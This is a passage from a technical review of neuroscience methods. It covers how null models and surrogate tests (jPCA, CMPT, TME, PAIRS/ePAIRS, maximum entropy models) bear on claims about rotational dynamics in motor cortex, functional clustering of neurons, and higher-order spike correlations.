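The squared distance from the centre, *x*₁² + *x*₂², then changes at the rate −2*ωx*₁*x*₂ + 2*ωx*₁*x*₂ = 0. The state therefore stays on a circle and moves round it at a constant speed. With six components, *M* has 36 entries but only 15 free numbers, and its eigenvectors define three planes, each with its own speed of rotation. jPCA orients every plane so that the overall rotation is anticlockwise, so the direction in a published plot is a convention. The finding is that the conditions rotate in the same direction as each other.

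Researchers measure the rotation by the *R*² of the skew-symmetric fit, or by the ratio of this *R*² to that of a fit in which *M* can be any matrix. A ratio of 1 means that pure rotation predicts the changes as well as the best linear rule.

### The first controls

Churchland and colleagues (2012) checked their result with three shuffles. Pandarinath, Gilja and colleagues (2015) repeated these shuffles in *Neural population dynamics in human motor cortex during movements*, which studied two people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. The participants moved a cursor to one of eight targets with a finger on a touchpad. The main rotation plane captured 61% of the variance in one participant and 27% in the other, compared with an average of 28% in the monkeys of the 2012 study.

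The first shuffle inverted each electrode's movement activity in a random half of the conditions, chosen separately for each electrode. The visible rotation disappeared, and rotation could explain a much smaller share of the changes in activity. This is a fair answer to the worry that jPCA finds rotations in any set of complicated responses, because inverting a response leaves it just as complicated. But like any ordinary shuffle, the inversions also destroy the correlations between electrodes. If two electrodes rise and fall together, they will still do so in about half of the conditions but will move in opposite directions in the rest, so their covariance averages out to about zero.

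The other two shuffles tested a narrower claim, that the state before a movement determines where in the cycle the rotation begins. One inverted the movement activity in every condition. The other joined the preparatory activity of one condition to the movement activity of another, with the same pairing for all electrodes. Pandarinath and colleagues expected some rotation to survive both, because neither breaks up the activity during the movement.

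### Rotations from tuned neurons with different latencies

Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, showed that these shuffles could not rule out ordinary tuning. They simulated 200 neurons during reaches in 13 directions. Leaving aside preparatory activity and a little noise, the rate of neuron *n* in condition *c* was

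½(1 + cos(*θ*ᶜ − *θ*ₙ)) × exp(−(*t* − *τ*ₙ)² / (2*σ*²)),

where *θ*ᶜ is the direction of the reach, *θ*ₙ is the neuron's preferred direction, *τ*ₙ is its latency and *σ* sets the duration of its response. Each neuron therefore produces the same bump of activity at the same time in every reach, and only the size of the bump depends on the direction. No neuron affects any other.

The tuning models in the 2012 study rotated only weakly, but they gave all neurons the same latency. Earlier recordings suggested that latencies in motor cortex vary with a standard deviation of about 70 milliseconds. With a standard deviation of 72 milliseconds and a *σ* of 56 milliseconds, the simulated population rotated clearly. Its ratio of rotational to unconstrained fit was 0.79, slightly above the 0.77 that Michaels and colleagues found in a monkey's motor cortex. Across their simulations, rotation increased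 rapidly once the latency spread exceeded *σ*.

The ratio is easy to raise because of a general property of activity that rises and falls back. The best *M* depends on how each component covaries with the rate of change of the others. For any two components,

Σ *x*₁ × (rate of change of *x*₂) + Σ *x*₂ × (rate of change of *x*₁) = final *x*₁*x*₂ − initial *x*₁*x*₂,

where the sums are over time, because the left side adds up all the changes in the product *x*₁*x*₂. If the activity starts and ends near zero, the right side is about zero. The two sums are then equal and opposite, which is the pattern of a skew-symmetric matrix. For two uncorrelated components with variances *v*₁ and *v*₂, the ratio comes to

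4*v*₁*v*₂ / (*v*₁ + *v*₂)².

This is 1 if the variances are equal, and 0.89 if one is twice the other. So a high ratio can simply mean that the activity returned to where it started. The components must also differ in timing, since both sums are zero if they rise and fall in step, but a spread of latencies is enough. The *R*² of the rotation is harder to raise, because it also depends on how much of the change any linear rule can predict.

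### A shuffle that keeps the latencies

To separate the two explanations, Michaels and colleagues developed the covariance-matched permutation test (CMPT). It creates each surrogate in four steps:

1. For each neuron separately, randomly reassign its complete time courses to the conditions.
2. Choose two conditions at random within one neuron and swap their time courses.
3. Keep the swap if it brings the table of covariances between neurons closer to the original, and otherwise undo it.
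4. Repeat the second and third steps until the table is at least 95% similar to the original, which generally takes many thousands of swaps.

CMPT changes only which responses from different neurons are paired in the same condition. Each neuron keeps its own time courses, unaltered, so its latency stays the same.

In the tuning model, swapping conditions changes only the sizes of the bumps, and after the first step these sizes are unrelated between neurons. Once jPCA subtracts the average over conditions, the neurons share almost no pattern, so the rotation disappears. Restoring the covariances makes neurons with overlapping responses respond strongly or weakly in the same conditions again, and the rotation returns. The p-value for the tuning model was 0.71.

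The result was different for a model in which two oscillators drove all the neurons. In that model, each reach has its own phase, which is the point in the cycle where the oscillation starts, and all the neurons share it. After the permutation, one neuron may have the phase of the third reach while another has that of the ninth, so the neurons no longer share a phase. Matching the covariances did not restore the rotation.

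| Data | Dynamical system? | Ratio of rotational to unconstrained fit | CMPT p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons tuned to velocity, with latencies | No | 0.79 | 0.71 | |
| Neurons also tuned to position, acceleration and jerk, with latencies | No | 0.89 | 0.09 | |
| Two oscillators | Yes | 0.97 | < 0.001 | 3.2 |
| Recurrent network trained to produce reaches | Yes | 0.74 | < 0.001 | 3.7 |
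| Monkey motor and premotor cortex | In dispute | 0.77 | < 0.001 | 4.1 |

The effect size is the difference between the real ratio and the surrogate average, measured in surrogate standard deviations. The raw ratio would rank the recording below both tuning models, while CMPT groups it with the dynamical systems. The richer tuning model gives the most reason to doubt the test, because its p-value of 0.09, though not significant, suggests that a still more realistic tuning model might come close to the threshold.

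Michaels and colleagues also checked whether their swaps had restored the conditions' original order. Surrogates closer to the original order did not rotate significantly better (*r* = 0.06 for the recording, *p* = 0.06).

They repeated the test on parts of the monkey recording and found that it generally needed more than 30 neurons and more than 8 conditions to reach significance. Many studies are at or below that limit. The study of people with ALS had exactly 8 conditions, and Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024) report in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* that 8 is the most common number in this literature.

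CMPT can also miss real dynamics. If an oscillator started at the same phase for every reach, swapping conditions would not change the phases, and the test would not reject the null hypothesis. Michaels and colleagues therefore recommend it as a control alongside jPCA, not as the only test of rotation.

Their trained network also raises doubts about the latencies. It was built without fixed tuning or delays, and many of its units changed their preferred direction during the reach. Yet when the researchers fitted a velocity-tuning model with a separate delay for each unit, the model explained an average of 63% of the variance, and the best-fitting delays varied about as widely as they do in recordings. The spread of latencies measured in motor cortex might therefore result partly from fitting a tuning model to a dynamical system.

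### The order in which the neurons peak

Lebedev and colleagues looked directly for a sequence in the same monkey's recording, which contained 218 neurons and 108 reaching conditions. They averaged each neuron's response over all conditions and sorted the neurons by peak time. A wave of activity appeared to pass through the population.

Sorting any set of smooth responses by peak time produces such a wave, even if the responses are random. Roughly the same order also appeared in individual conditions, which is better evidence because each of the 108 conditions contributed less than 1% to the average used for sorting. When the researchers divided the neurons into early, middle and late groups and plotted the groups' average rates against one another, every condition traced a similar loop. Shuffling the conditions separately for each neuron hardly changed the loops.

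They then simulated 218 neurons with no tuning. Each neuron responded with a Gaussian bump of random size, 1 millisecond later than the neuron before it. jPCA returned noise, but it returned circles when the whole sequence started at 50 milliseconds in half of the conditions and at 200 milliseconds in the other half. If all the neurons peaked together, there were no circles, even when the onset differed between conditions.

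Lebedev and colleagues attribute the initial failure to ill-conditioned data, meaning that the conditions were too similar for jPCA to work properly. But subtracting the average across conditions explains it more simply. If the sequence is the same in every condition, the subtraction removes it, leaving only the random variation in size, which the neurons don't share. With two onsets, the average is halfway between the early and late sequences. Subtracting it leaves half the difference between them in one group of conditions and the same pattern with its sign reversed in the other. Each neuron has this pattern at its own latency, so a wave remains.

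They also object to the subtraction itself, because the equation for the dynamical system describes the actual firing rates. For a linear system, however, the subtraction does no harm. Suppose that every condition follows the same matrix *A* and receives the same input *u*(*t*):

rate of change of *x*ᶜ = *A* *x*ᶜ + *u*(*t*).

The average over conditions, *x̄*, obeys the same equation. Subtracting one from the other gives

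rate of change of (*x*ᶜ − *x̄*) = *A* (*x*ᶜ − *x̄*).

The shared input disappears and *A* stays the same. The objection is stronger if the system is nonlinear or if *A* differs between conditions, as in their example of springs with different masses and stiffnesses.

In another demonstration, they used regression to find weighted sums of the 218 neurons that traced a circle or a figure of eight. The weights also worked on conditions left out of the regression, which shows that the population's activity indicates elapsed time in a similar way for every reach, so a weighted sum can trace almost any function of time. This is weaker evidence against jPCA, which can use only the six largest components, because a figure of eight found by regression on all the neurons may account for very little of their activity.

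### Travelling waves

Kuzmina and colleagues separated two claims about rotation. The first is that the state follows a curved path in a single condition, and the second is that many conditions rotate together in the same direction, which they call structural rotation. They found that a travelling wave, in which neurons peak one after another, is sufficient but not necessary for rotation in a single condition. It is sufficient partly because smooth, shifted signals have oscillating components.

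A wave alone is not enough to produce structural rotation. In simulations, structural rotation appeared when the wave's average size varied a lot between conditions relative to the random variation among neurons within a condition. The shared rotation disappeared when there was too much variation within conditions.

They introduced the gyration number to compare datasets. It is computed from the matrix that records how each neuron's activity covaries with the rate of change of every other neuron's. The imaginary parts of the matrix's two largest eigenvalues measure rotation, and the real parts measure expansion or decay, each as a share of the total size of all the eigenvalues. This avoids reducing the data to six components first. But by the same algebra as for the ratio of fits, the real parts can arise only if the activity ends in a different state from where it started. A time window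 that cuts off a response halfway can therefore lower the apparent rotation.

Kuzmina and colleagues applied the measure to 59 recordings from five datasets. All showed a travelling wave, but some showed no rotation, including one from the supplementary motor area (a region involved in planning movements) while monkeys grasped objects. In recordings from somatosensory cortex during grasping, whether any rotation appeared depended on whether the smoothing filter was 10 or 20 milliseconds wide.

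They conclude that structural rotation only indicates a wave of activity and gives no insight into the system that generates it. The first claim is hard to reconcile with their own finding that some recordings had a wave without rotation. They suggest that neurons fire in a fixed order during reaching, whereas in grasping the order changes between conditions. If so, structural rotation shows at least that the order is consistent across conditions. The second claim is more reasonable, since neurons can fire in sequence if they excite one another, share an input that arrives with different delays, or belong to successive stages of processing. As Lebedev and colleagues note, jPCA would even find rotations in neurons combined from different monkeys.

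### Tests against matched surrogates

Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) tested motor cortex for linear dynamics in general, which include rotations. A linear dynamical system fitted 28 components of the population's activity better than it fitted surrogate-T, surrogate-TN or surrogate-TNC data. Of the features preserved in the surrogates, the covariance across conditions, which reflects tuning, improved their fit the most.

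A likely reason is that similar conditions are easier to describe with one matrix. In 28 dimensions, *A* has 784 entries, and 28 independent steps from one moment to the next determine them. If the conditions are mixtures of a few basic patterns, the matrix has far fewer different steps to match. This makes surrogate-TNC a demanding control, and the recording still exceeded it.

Outside motor cortex, rotations are also stronger than in TME surrogates. When Kalidindi and colleagues recorded from monkeys resisting a sudden push to the arm, the *R*² for rotation was 0.41 for 553 neurons in motor cortex and 0.49 for 219 neurons in somatosensory and parietal cortex, which process signals from the body (p < 0.001 for both). Rotation was also significant in a somatosensory area during ordinary reaching, with an average *R*² of 0.51 in two monkeys. In their artificial networks, feedback from the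 arm could produce significant rotations without recurrent connections.

But feedback can't explain all the activity in motor cortex. Complex activity begins there 100 to 150 milliseconds before the arm moves, too early to be caused by feedback from that movement. Kalidindi and colleagues suggest that the rotations may reflect connections within motor cortex, inputs from elsewhere, or both.

Rotations have also been tested during speech. In *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech*, Stavisky, Willett and colleagues (2019) recorded from the hand area of motor cortex in two people with paralysed limbs who could still talk. The participants said ten short words, and the researchers analysed activity from 150 milliseconds before the sound began to 100 milliseconds after. In one participant, rotation had an *R*² of 0.61 and was significantly stronger than in 1,000 TME surrogates.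 In the other, it had an *R*² of 0.15 and was not significantly stronger than in the surrogates.

The second participant's electrodes were older and picked up much weaker speech-related activity, so his result is weak evidence that rotations were absent. The first participant's result is more interesting because damage to this area does not prevent people from speaking, which means the area's rotations can't be essential for speech. Stavisky and colleagues suggest that the area may receive a copy of commands that other regions generate.

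### Which null answers the sequence explanation?

The results that seem to conflict concern different claims. A visible rotation is weak evidence of more than a sequence of smooth responses, because smooth responses with different latencies can produce one. A rotation that exceeds a matched null is stronger evidence, but the controls differ in which features of the data they preserve.

| Control | Latency of each neuron | Covariance between neurons | Covariance between conditions |
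|---|---|---|---|
| Inverting half of the conditions | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| Plain shuffle of conditions | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| CMPT | Kept | Nearly kept | Not matched |
| TME, surrogate-TNC | Lost | Kept on average | Kept on average |

TME does not rule out the sequence explanation, because its surrogates have no consistent order of firing. A sequence of responses could therefore still explain the TME results from motor cortex, somatosensory cortex and speech.

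CMPT does answer it, at least when each neuron's latency is the same in every condition. The surrogates have the same sequence as the recording and nearly the same covariances between neurons, so neither can account for the difference in rotation. Lebedev and colleagues found a sequence in one monkey's recording, and Michaels and colleagues found more rotation in the same recording than in CMPT's surrogates. Both findings can be correct. The neurons peak in a fairly consistent order, and the differences between reaches are also coordinated across the population in a way that this order doesn't explain.

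The evidence from CMPT comes from only one monkey's recording, and the simulated neurons that the test did not flag each had the same latency in every reach. It therefore doesn't show how the test would treat a sequence that starts earlier for some reaches than for others. Lebedev and colleagues obtained circles from such a sequence, and imperfect alignment of the conditions could produce these timing differences in a real recording.

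CMPT also doesn't match the covariance between conditions, while TME doesn't keep the latencies. A pattern that depends on both the covariance and the latencies could, in principle, exceed both nulls. It is reassuring that the simulation with velocity tuning, which combined cosine tuning with varied latencies, did not exceed CMPT. An analyst could address this more directly by accepting only swaps that also bring the covariances between conditions closer to the original.

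### Evidence from the shape of the tensor

Seely and colleagues found that reconstructing the data takes fewer basic patterns across conditions than across neurons, both for motor cortex recordings and for dynamical models. This finding doesn't depend on looking for rotations.

The reason is easiest to see for a linear system. Suppose that the starting states of all the conditions are weighted sums of *k* patterns *p*₁, …, *p*ₖ, with weights *w*ᵢ(*c*). Applying *A* repeatedly gives

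*x*(*c*, *t*) = Σ *w*ᵢ(*c*) × *A*ᵗ*p*ᵢ, summed over *i* from 1 to *k*.

The response to every condition is then a weighted sum of the same *k* basic responses, however long the recording lasts. But *A* can move the activity into new combinations of neurons, so the number of patterns across neurons may keep growing. If neurons instead track *m* external variables without delays, every neuron's response is a weighted sum of *m* basic responses, while the responses to different conditions can vary as much as the movements do.

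Latencies complicate this argument too. In Michaels and colleagues' tuning model, every reach is a weighted sum of three basic responses, because cos(*θ*ᶜ − *θ*ₙ) = cos *θ*ᶜ cos *θ*ₙ + sin *θ*ᶜ sin *θ*ₙ. Across neurons, the model needs more than three patterns, because each latency shifts the bump to a different time. Such a population would also be simplest across conditions, as motor cortex is, even though it has no dynamics. The curved reaches in one of Seely and colleagues' datasets should be more informative, because the hand's velocity then follows a different time course in each condition. To use them against the sequence explanation, an analyst would have to give the simulated tuned neurons realistic latencies as well as the recorded velocities.

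## Do neurons form functional groups, or is their selectivity random?

A population can produce a clean readout or a rotation whether or not its neurons divide into groups with different roles. Neuroscientists call the population categorical if they do. In a population with random mixed selectivity, each neuron responds to its own combination of variables, and the combinations vary continuously across the population. A categorical population can also have mixed selectivity. If half the neurons have a firing rate of 2*s* + *d* and the other half *s* − *d*, where *s* is the stimulus and *d* is the decision, every neuron responds to both variables, but there are only two types of neuron.

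To test for groups, an analyst treats each neuron as a point whose coordinates describe its response to each condition or task variable. The null hypothesis is that the points form a single cloud, usually Gaussian, without clusters.

Clustering alone can't test whether neurons form groups, because a clustering algorithm will find clusters in any cloud of points. K-means, a common algorithm, divides points into *k* groups so that each point is close to the centre of its group. If the points come from a one-dimensional Gaussian and *k* is 2, it cuts the cloud in half at the mean. The centres of the two halves are then 1.6 standard deviations apart, while the standard deviation within each half is only 0.6 of the original, so the halves could easily be mistaken for two types of neuron.

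### How PAIRS measures crowding

Raposo and colleagues used a test called PAIRS, the projection angle index of response similarity, in a 2014 study of rodent parietal cortex. It measures whether neurons have closer neighbours than they would in a random cloud:

1. Reduce each neuron's profile to a vector with a few components, usually by PCA.
2. Calculate the angle between every pair of vectors. Two neurons with the same pattern of responses have an angle of zero, even if one fires much more strongly.
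3. For each neuron, take the mean angle to its *k* nearest neighbours, then find the median of these means across the population.
4. Do the same for many sets of random vectors from a Gaussian, with the same number of neurons and dimensions.

The index is

PAIRS = (random median − data median) / random median.

The index is zero if the neurons' profiles are as close together as the random vectors, and approaches 1 if nearly every neuron has neighbours with almost the same profile. A negative index means the profiles are more evenly spaced than expected by chance.

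### Why the covariance of the null matters

The choice of Gaussian can determine the result. Suppose *N* vectors point in random directions in a plane, with all directions equally likely. The gap between adjacent directions averages 360/*N* degrees. A vector's nearest neighbour is across the smaller of the two gaps beside it, which averages half as much, 180/*N* degrees, or 1.8 degrees for 100 neurons. The median is lower, about 1.25 degrees, because a few isolated vectors raise the mean.

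Now suppose the cloud is still a single Gaussian but is longer in one direction, as happens when the two coordinates are correlated. More vectors then point along the long axis and crowd together there.

| Length of cloud relative to width | Correlation between coordinates | Median nearest-neighbour angle, 100 neurons | Index against a round Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.25° | 0 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.85° | 0.32 |
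| 5 | 0.92 | 0.58° | 0.54 |

None of these clouds contains clusters, so an index of 0.54 may reflect only a strong correlation. The mean angle stays at about 1.8 degrees in all three because the few vectors away from the long axis have more distant neighbours, which offsets the crowding elsewhere. The median angle shows the crowding because it depends on the typical neuron.

The elliptical version of the test, ePAIRS, solves this problem by drawing the random vectors from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the data. The random cloud is then as elongated as the real one, so elongation alone can't produce a high index. Covariance-matched draws can also serve as a baseline for the dictionaries that researchers extract from language models.

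### A continuum can fail the test too

A significant ePAIRS result shows that the profiles don't come from one Gaussian. They may still vary without gaps. Suppose that every neuron has the same tuning curve, shifted to its own preferred direction *p*:

rate relative to baseline = cos(*θ* − *p*) + cos(2(*θ* − *p*)),

where *θ* is the direction of a reach and the preferred directions are spread at random around the full circle. Each neuron's profile is the vector (cos *p*, sin *p*, cos 2*p*, sin 2*p*). These four coordinates have equal variances and no correlation, so the matched Gaussian is a round cloud in four dimensions.

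With 100 neurons, the median nearest-neighbour angle in that cloud is about 18 degrees. In the data it is about 2 degrees, because all the neurons lie along a single closed curve. The index is about 0.9, even though any division of these neurons into groups would be arbitrary. Neurons that respond with the same time course but at different latencies can fail the test for the same reason. A better null for such a population would keep the shape of the responses and spread the preferred directions or latencies evenly.

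### Studies that found groups

Several studies have reported groups in orbitofrontal cortex, including one in rats by Hirokawa and colleagues (2019). In *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards*, Hocker, Brody and colleagues (2021) analysed 659 units from rats that chose between a certain reward and a risky one. They found five clusters both when they described each unit by its average time course and when they used 19 average rates for different choices, offers and outcomes. For two of the clusters, around two thirds of the units were the same under both descriptions. The responses were more crowded than a Gaussian reference, as measured by PAIRS.

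Hocker and colleagues found that all five clusters encoded the rat's choice, its reward and the outcome of the previous trial, so none specialized in a single variable. Only one cluster clearly differed from the others, by encoding the previous outcome shortly before the choice.

Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019) analysed 1,008 neurons recorded while monkeys chose between two juices (*Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*). They clustered the responses without using any task variables, then looked for the set of variables whose grouping of the neurons best matched the clusters. They concluded that the population was categorical and encoded the value of each offer, the value of the chosen juice and which juice the monkey chose.

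However, each point in this analysis was a response, defined as one neuron's activity in one time window. The 1,008 neurons produced 2,047 responses that varied with the task. A neuron that encodes an offer early in the trial and the choice later can therefore belong to two clusters, so categorical responses are compatible with neurons that change roles.

Onken and colleagues also showed how an older criterion could mislead. Under that criterion, it was a sign of two categories if two variables explained few responses equally well. They simulated points spread evenly through a banana-shaped region, added a second cluster nearby, and chose variables at the two tips of the banana. The criterion gave a significant division between the tips (p < 0.001), although the banana had no gap.

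*Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* (Yang, Tipparaju and colleagues, 2022) used far more data, about 20,000 neurons from two sets of recordings. The mice felt the position of an object with their whiskers, waited, and licked left or right. The researchers described each neuron's time course by 26 principal components and found a significant ePAIRS result (P < 0.001). They then divided 7,340 neurons from the first set into 94 putative clusters. Other clustering methods reproduced 59 of these clusters, which contained 74% of the neurons.

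Yang and colleagues interpreted the ePAIRS result as evidence against a continuum of response profiles, but it is evidence only against a Gaussian one. Similar responses at continuously varying times could also produce it. Their other evidence is more persuasive. Matching clusters appeared in the second set of recordings, with similar proportions of neurons in each, and neurons in the same cluster fluctuated together from trial to trial more than neurons in different clusters did. But an uneven continuum would also recur across mice, and neurons close together on it might share more input. The inputs they traced from the thalamus and other cortical areas reached all the functional populations, though with different strengths, so the groups don't correspond to entirely separate circuits.

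*Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* (Osako, Buschman and Sur, 2025) conflicts most directly with Raposo and colleagues, who had found no categories in parietal cortex. Osako and colleagues recorded 515 neurons in the prefrontal cortex and 241 in the parietal cortex of mice that compared two tones. They described each neuron by 16 numbers, one for each combination of four tone pairs and four trial periods. The ePAIRS test was significant in both areas (p < 0.001), but not for activity before the first tone, which suggests that the result depended on processing the task.

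Osako and colleagues then fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the profiles and chose the number of Gaussians using a score that penalises extra parameters. The best mixture had four clusters in prefrontal cortex and three in parietal cortex. One prefrontal cluster mainly distinguished the tones while they played, and another held information during the delays. The parietal clusters were less specialised. A mixture of several Gaussians can also best fit a curved continuum, so the number of clusters is weaker evidence for functional groups than the difference in what the clusters encode.

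### One test across the mouse cortex

In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied the same test to many brain areas during a single task. Their preprint covers 13,733 neurons from 43 regions of the mouse cortex, recorded by the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium of research groups. According to SciTechDaily's *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible*, *Nature* published the study in July 2026, with more than 14,000 neurons from 43 regions.

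The mice turned a wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen. In some blocks of trials the image appeared on the left 80% of the time, and in others on the right. The researchers fitted each neuron's activity with eight variables:

- the type of block;
- the side and contrast of the image;
- the mouse's choice and its outcome;
- the movement of the wheel, the whiskers and the tongue.

Adding up each variable's effect over the trial gave every neuron a profile of eight numbers. The analysis excluded neurons that the variables explained poorly, then regions with fewer than 50 neurons left.

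Posani and colleagues used k-means to cluster the profiles in each region, choosing the *k* that maximised the silhouette score. This score is high when neurons are close to the other members of their cluster and far from neurons outside it. They then repeated the clustering on surrogate datasets, drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean, covariance and number of neurons as the data, and compared the scores.

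Only the primary visual area, the primary auditory area and one part of the primary somatosensory area passed after a correction for multiple comparisons. In the primary visual area, three of the five apparent groups were also visible in a surrogate dataset without any clusters, which shows why the control was necessary. The region passed only because its groups were more distinct than those in the surrogates.

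The three regions are less specialised than news reports suggested. In the preprint, neurons in the primary visual area formed five clusters, but these did not correspond to different visual features. Two reflected the type of block, two reflected whisker movement, and only one involved the image, together with the mouse's choice. SciTechDaily, by contrast, describes visual neurons as more likely to respond consistently to particular sensory features.

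The silhouette score relative to the surrogates fell from sensory areas to areas further along the cortical hierarchy (rank correlation −0.63). The trend was nearly as strong (−0.62) when the researchers replaced the eight fitted effects with average firing rates in 16 conditions, so it doesn't depend on the model used to fit those effects. But they measured the score in standard deviations of the surrogates, which tends to give higher values when there are more neurons, so regions with different sample sizes aren't directly comparable.

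Neurons formed significant clusters when the researchers combined all the cortical regions that had not shown significant clustering individually. The same was true of such regions in the somatomotor and medial cortex, but not in the prefrontal cortex. This fits a cortex in which areas differ from each other while neurons within an area vary continuously. But combining regions also increases the number of neurons, so weak clusters within single regions could contribute to the result.

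The silhouette score may miss some groups. When Hocker and colleagues simulated five clusters with a covariance like that of their recordings, the score was highest for two. Posani and colleagues used the same score both to choose the number of clusters and to test for them, so the regions that did not pass may still contain groups. Their method did find groups in three regions and in the combined populations.

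Clustering can also limit how many dimensions a population's activity has. If all the neurons in each of *k* groups respond identically, the population has at most *k* distinct responses, so its activity can occupy at most *k* dimensions. Consistent with this, activity spread over more dimensions in the regions with weaker clustering. The Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades* reports the researchers' view that higher-dimensional activity is useful because the brain can reuse it for many tasks.

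### Random and minimal selectivity

Selectivity can also change as an animal learns. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded from two monkeys, starting with their first session on a new task. The monkeys saw a colour, blue or green, and then a shape, a square or a diamond. A reward followed only a blue square or a green diamond, so predicting it required both colour and shape, combined as an exclusive-or (XOR).

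The researchers recorded 376 neurons in this experiment and fitted each one with three coefficients, for colour, shape and XOR. They compared the covariance of the coefficients with two models. In the random model, the coefficients come from a round Gaussian, so neurons are equally selective for all three variables on average. In the minimal model, neurons respond only to XOR, which is enough to predict the reward. Wójcik and colleagues showed that this arrangement keeps firing rates as low as possible while still solving the task. With a total variance of 3, the models are:

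| Model | Colour variance | Shape variance | XOR variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimal | 0 | 0 | 3 |

All the covariances between different coefficients are zero in both models.

In the first of four learning stages, the neurons did not differ significantly from the random model (P = 0.316). By the last stage, their selectivity had shifted away from the random model and towards the minimal model (P < 0.001 for both). Colour and shape also became harder to decode from the population, while decoding of XOR did not change significantly. The electrodes were moved before every session to find new neurons, so these changes were measured across the population and not within individual neurons.

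In this experiment XOR also matched the expected reward, so the neurons might have learned to signal reward instead. The researchers avoided this problem in a second experiment by adding two new colours and analysing activity before the shape appeared, when the monkeys couldn't yet predict the reward. At first the neurons mainly distinguished new colours from familiar ones. In the second stage their selectivity was consistent with the random model (P = 0.42), and in the last two stages it moved towards a minimal model again (P = 0.004 and 0.008). The researchers found a similar change in older recordings from four monkeys that learned to match shapes.

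This is good evidence that learning changes which variables the neurons encode, but not that they form groups, because both models are single Gaussians. If a third of the neurons responded only to colour, a third only to shape and a third only to XOR, all equally strongly, the population would be perfectly categorical. Its three variances would still be equal and its covariances zero, exactly as in the random model. Linear decoders wouldn't normally reveal the difference either, because the distances between the population's responses to different conditions depend only on these variances and covariances. PAIRS would reveal it, since every neuron would have many neighbours with the same profile.

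The minimal model is an extreme case of the elongated cloud that ePAIRS assumes in its null model. A population could therefore become much more selective for the relevant variable during learning without changing its ePAIRS result.

### Area, task or null?

| Study | Area | What each neuron's profile contains | Comparison | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hocker and colleagues | Rat orbitofrontal cortex | Time course, or 19 average rates | Gaussian | Yes |
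| Yang and colleagues | Mouse frontal cortex | Time course, as 26 components | Gaussian with matched covariance | Yes |
| Osako and colleagues | Mouse prefrontal and parietal cortex | 16 average responses | Gaussian with matched covariance | Yes |
| Posani and colleagues | Mouse cortex, many regions | Effects of eight variables | Gaussian with matched covariance | In three primary sensory regions |
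| Wójcik and colleagues | Monkey prefrontal cortex | Effects of three variables | Random and minimal models | Not tested |

Brain area explains part of the disagreement. Posani and colleagues found differences between regions that can't come from the species or the task, because both were the same throughout. But area can't explain why two studies of rodent parietal cortex reached opposite conclusions. It doesn't explain the results from frontal cortex either. Yang and colleagues recorded neurons in the secondary motor cortex, which did not pass Posani and colleagues' test.

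The summary statistic and the profiles are more likely causes of the conflict in frontal cortex than the null, since both studies used a Gaussian with the covariance of the data. ePAIRS depends on each neuron's nearest neighbours, so it can detect many small groups, or a curve, that a score for a few large clusters might miss. A full time course can also distinguish neurons that have the same total selectivity but are selective at different times. The sample sizes differed too. Yang and colleagues analysed thousands of neurons from one area, which makes even a small departure from a Gaussian significant, while some regions in the other study may have had little more than 50 neurons.

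Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers choose neurons. Liam Paninski, a senior author of the study across the mouse cortex, says in The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* that single-electrode experiments can overlook quieter cells that respond to a range of stimuli. This may apply to older reports of specialised neurons, but Yang and colleagues and Osako and colleagues used multi-electrode probes and still found groups.

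The effect of the task is harder to judge. Stefano Fusi, another senior author, told The Transmitter that neurons might respond differently in more emotional, realistic situations. The monkeys' learning also suggests that recordings from the same area could differ because one group of animals had more training. To separate these causes, researchers could apply ePAIRS and the silhouette test to the same recordings, with equal numbers of neurons from each area and stage of training. They would also need surrogates whose profiles vary continuously along a curve, because neither test's Gaussian null can distinguish such a population from one with groups.

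## Do spike patterns exceed what firing rates and pairwise correlations predict?

Firing rates averaged over many repeats don't show which neurons fired together on any one occasion. To keep that information, researchers divide a recording into short bins, often of 20 milliseconds, and describe each bin by a pattern with a 1 for every neuron that fired and a 0 for every neuron that didn't. Ten neurons have 1,024 possible patterns, and 100 neurons have about 10³⁰, far more than any experiment could sample.

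In *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*, Schneidman, Berry and colleagues (2006) recorded 40 cells in a salamander's retina while it responded to films of natural scenes. The correlations between cells were weak, with 90% of the coefficients between −0.02 and 0.1. Yet ten of the 40 cells fired in the same time bin several times a minute. If the cells had fired independently at their observed rates, this would have happened once every three weeks.

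Such events might come from higher-order structure, meaning that three or more neurons fire together more often than their pairwise correlations predict. Or they might come from many weak pairwise correlations adding up, since 40 cells form 780 pairs.

### The pairwise model as a null

To separate the two, Schneidman and colleagues used the pairwise maximum entropy model. It applies the same principle as TME to zeros and ones: of all the distributions over patterns with the observed firing rates and pairwise correlations, it is the most random. Its formula is

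*P*(*r*) = (1/*Z*) × exp(Σ *h*ᵢ*r*ᵢ + Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*r*ᵢ*r*ⱼ),

where *r*ᵢ is 1 if neuron *i* fires and 0 if not, the second sum covers each pair once, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. A computer adjusts the biases *h*ᵢ and the couplings *J*ᵢⱼ until the model has the right rates and correlations. A coupling is not the same as a correlation. In one group of retinal cells, two cells had almost no coupling but were clearly correlated, because both had strong couplings to a third.

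The formula has no term for triplets, so it can serve as a null model for higher-order structure. Three neurons with identical statistics show how. Let *p*₀ be the probability of silence, *p*₁ the probability that one particular neuron fires alone, *p*₂ that one particular pair fires without the third, and *p*₃ that all three fire. The model makes these proportional to 1, exp(*h*), exp(2*h* + *J*) and exp(3*h* + 3*J*). It follows, as Barreiro, Gjorgjieva and colleagues (2014) point out in *When Do Microcircuits Produce Beyond-Pairwise Correlations?*, that

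*p*₃/*p*₀ = (*p*₂/*p*₁)³.

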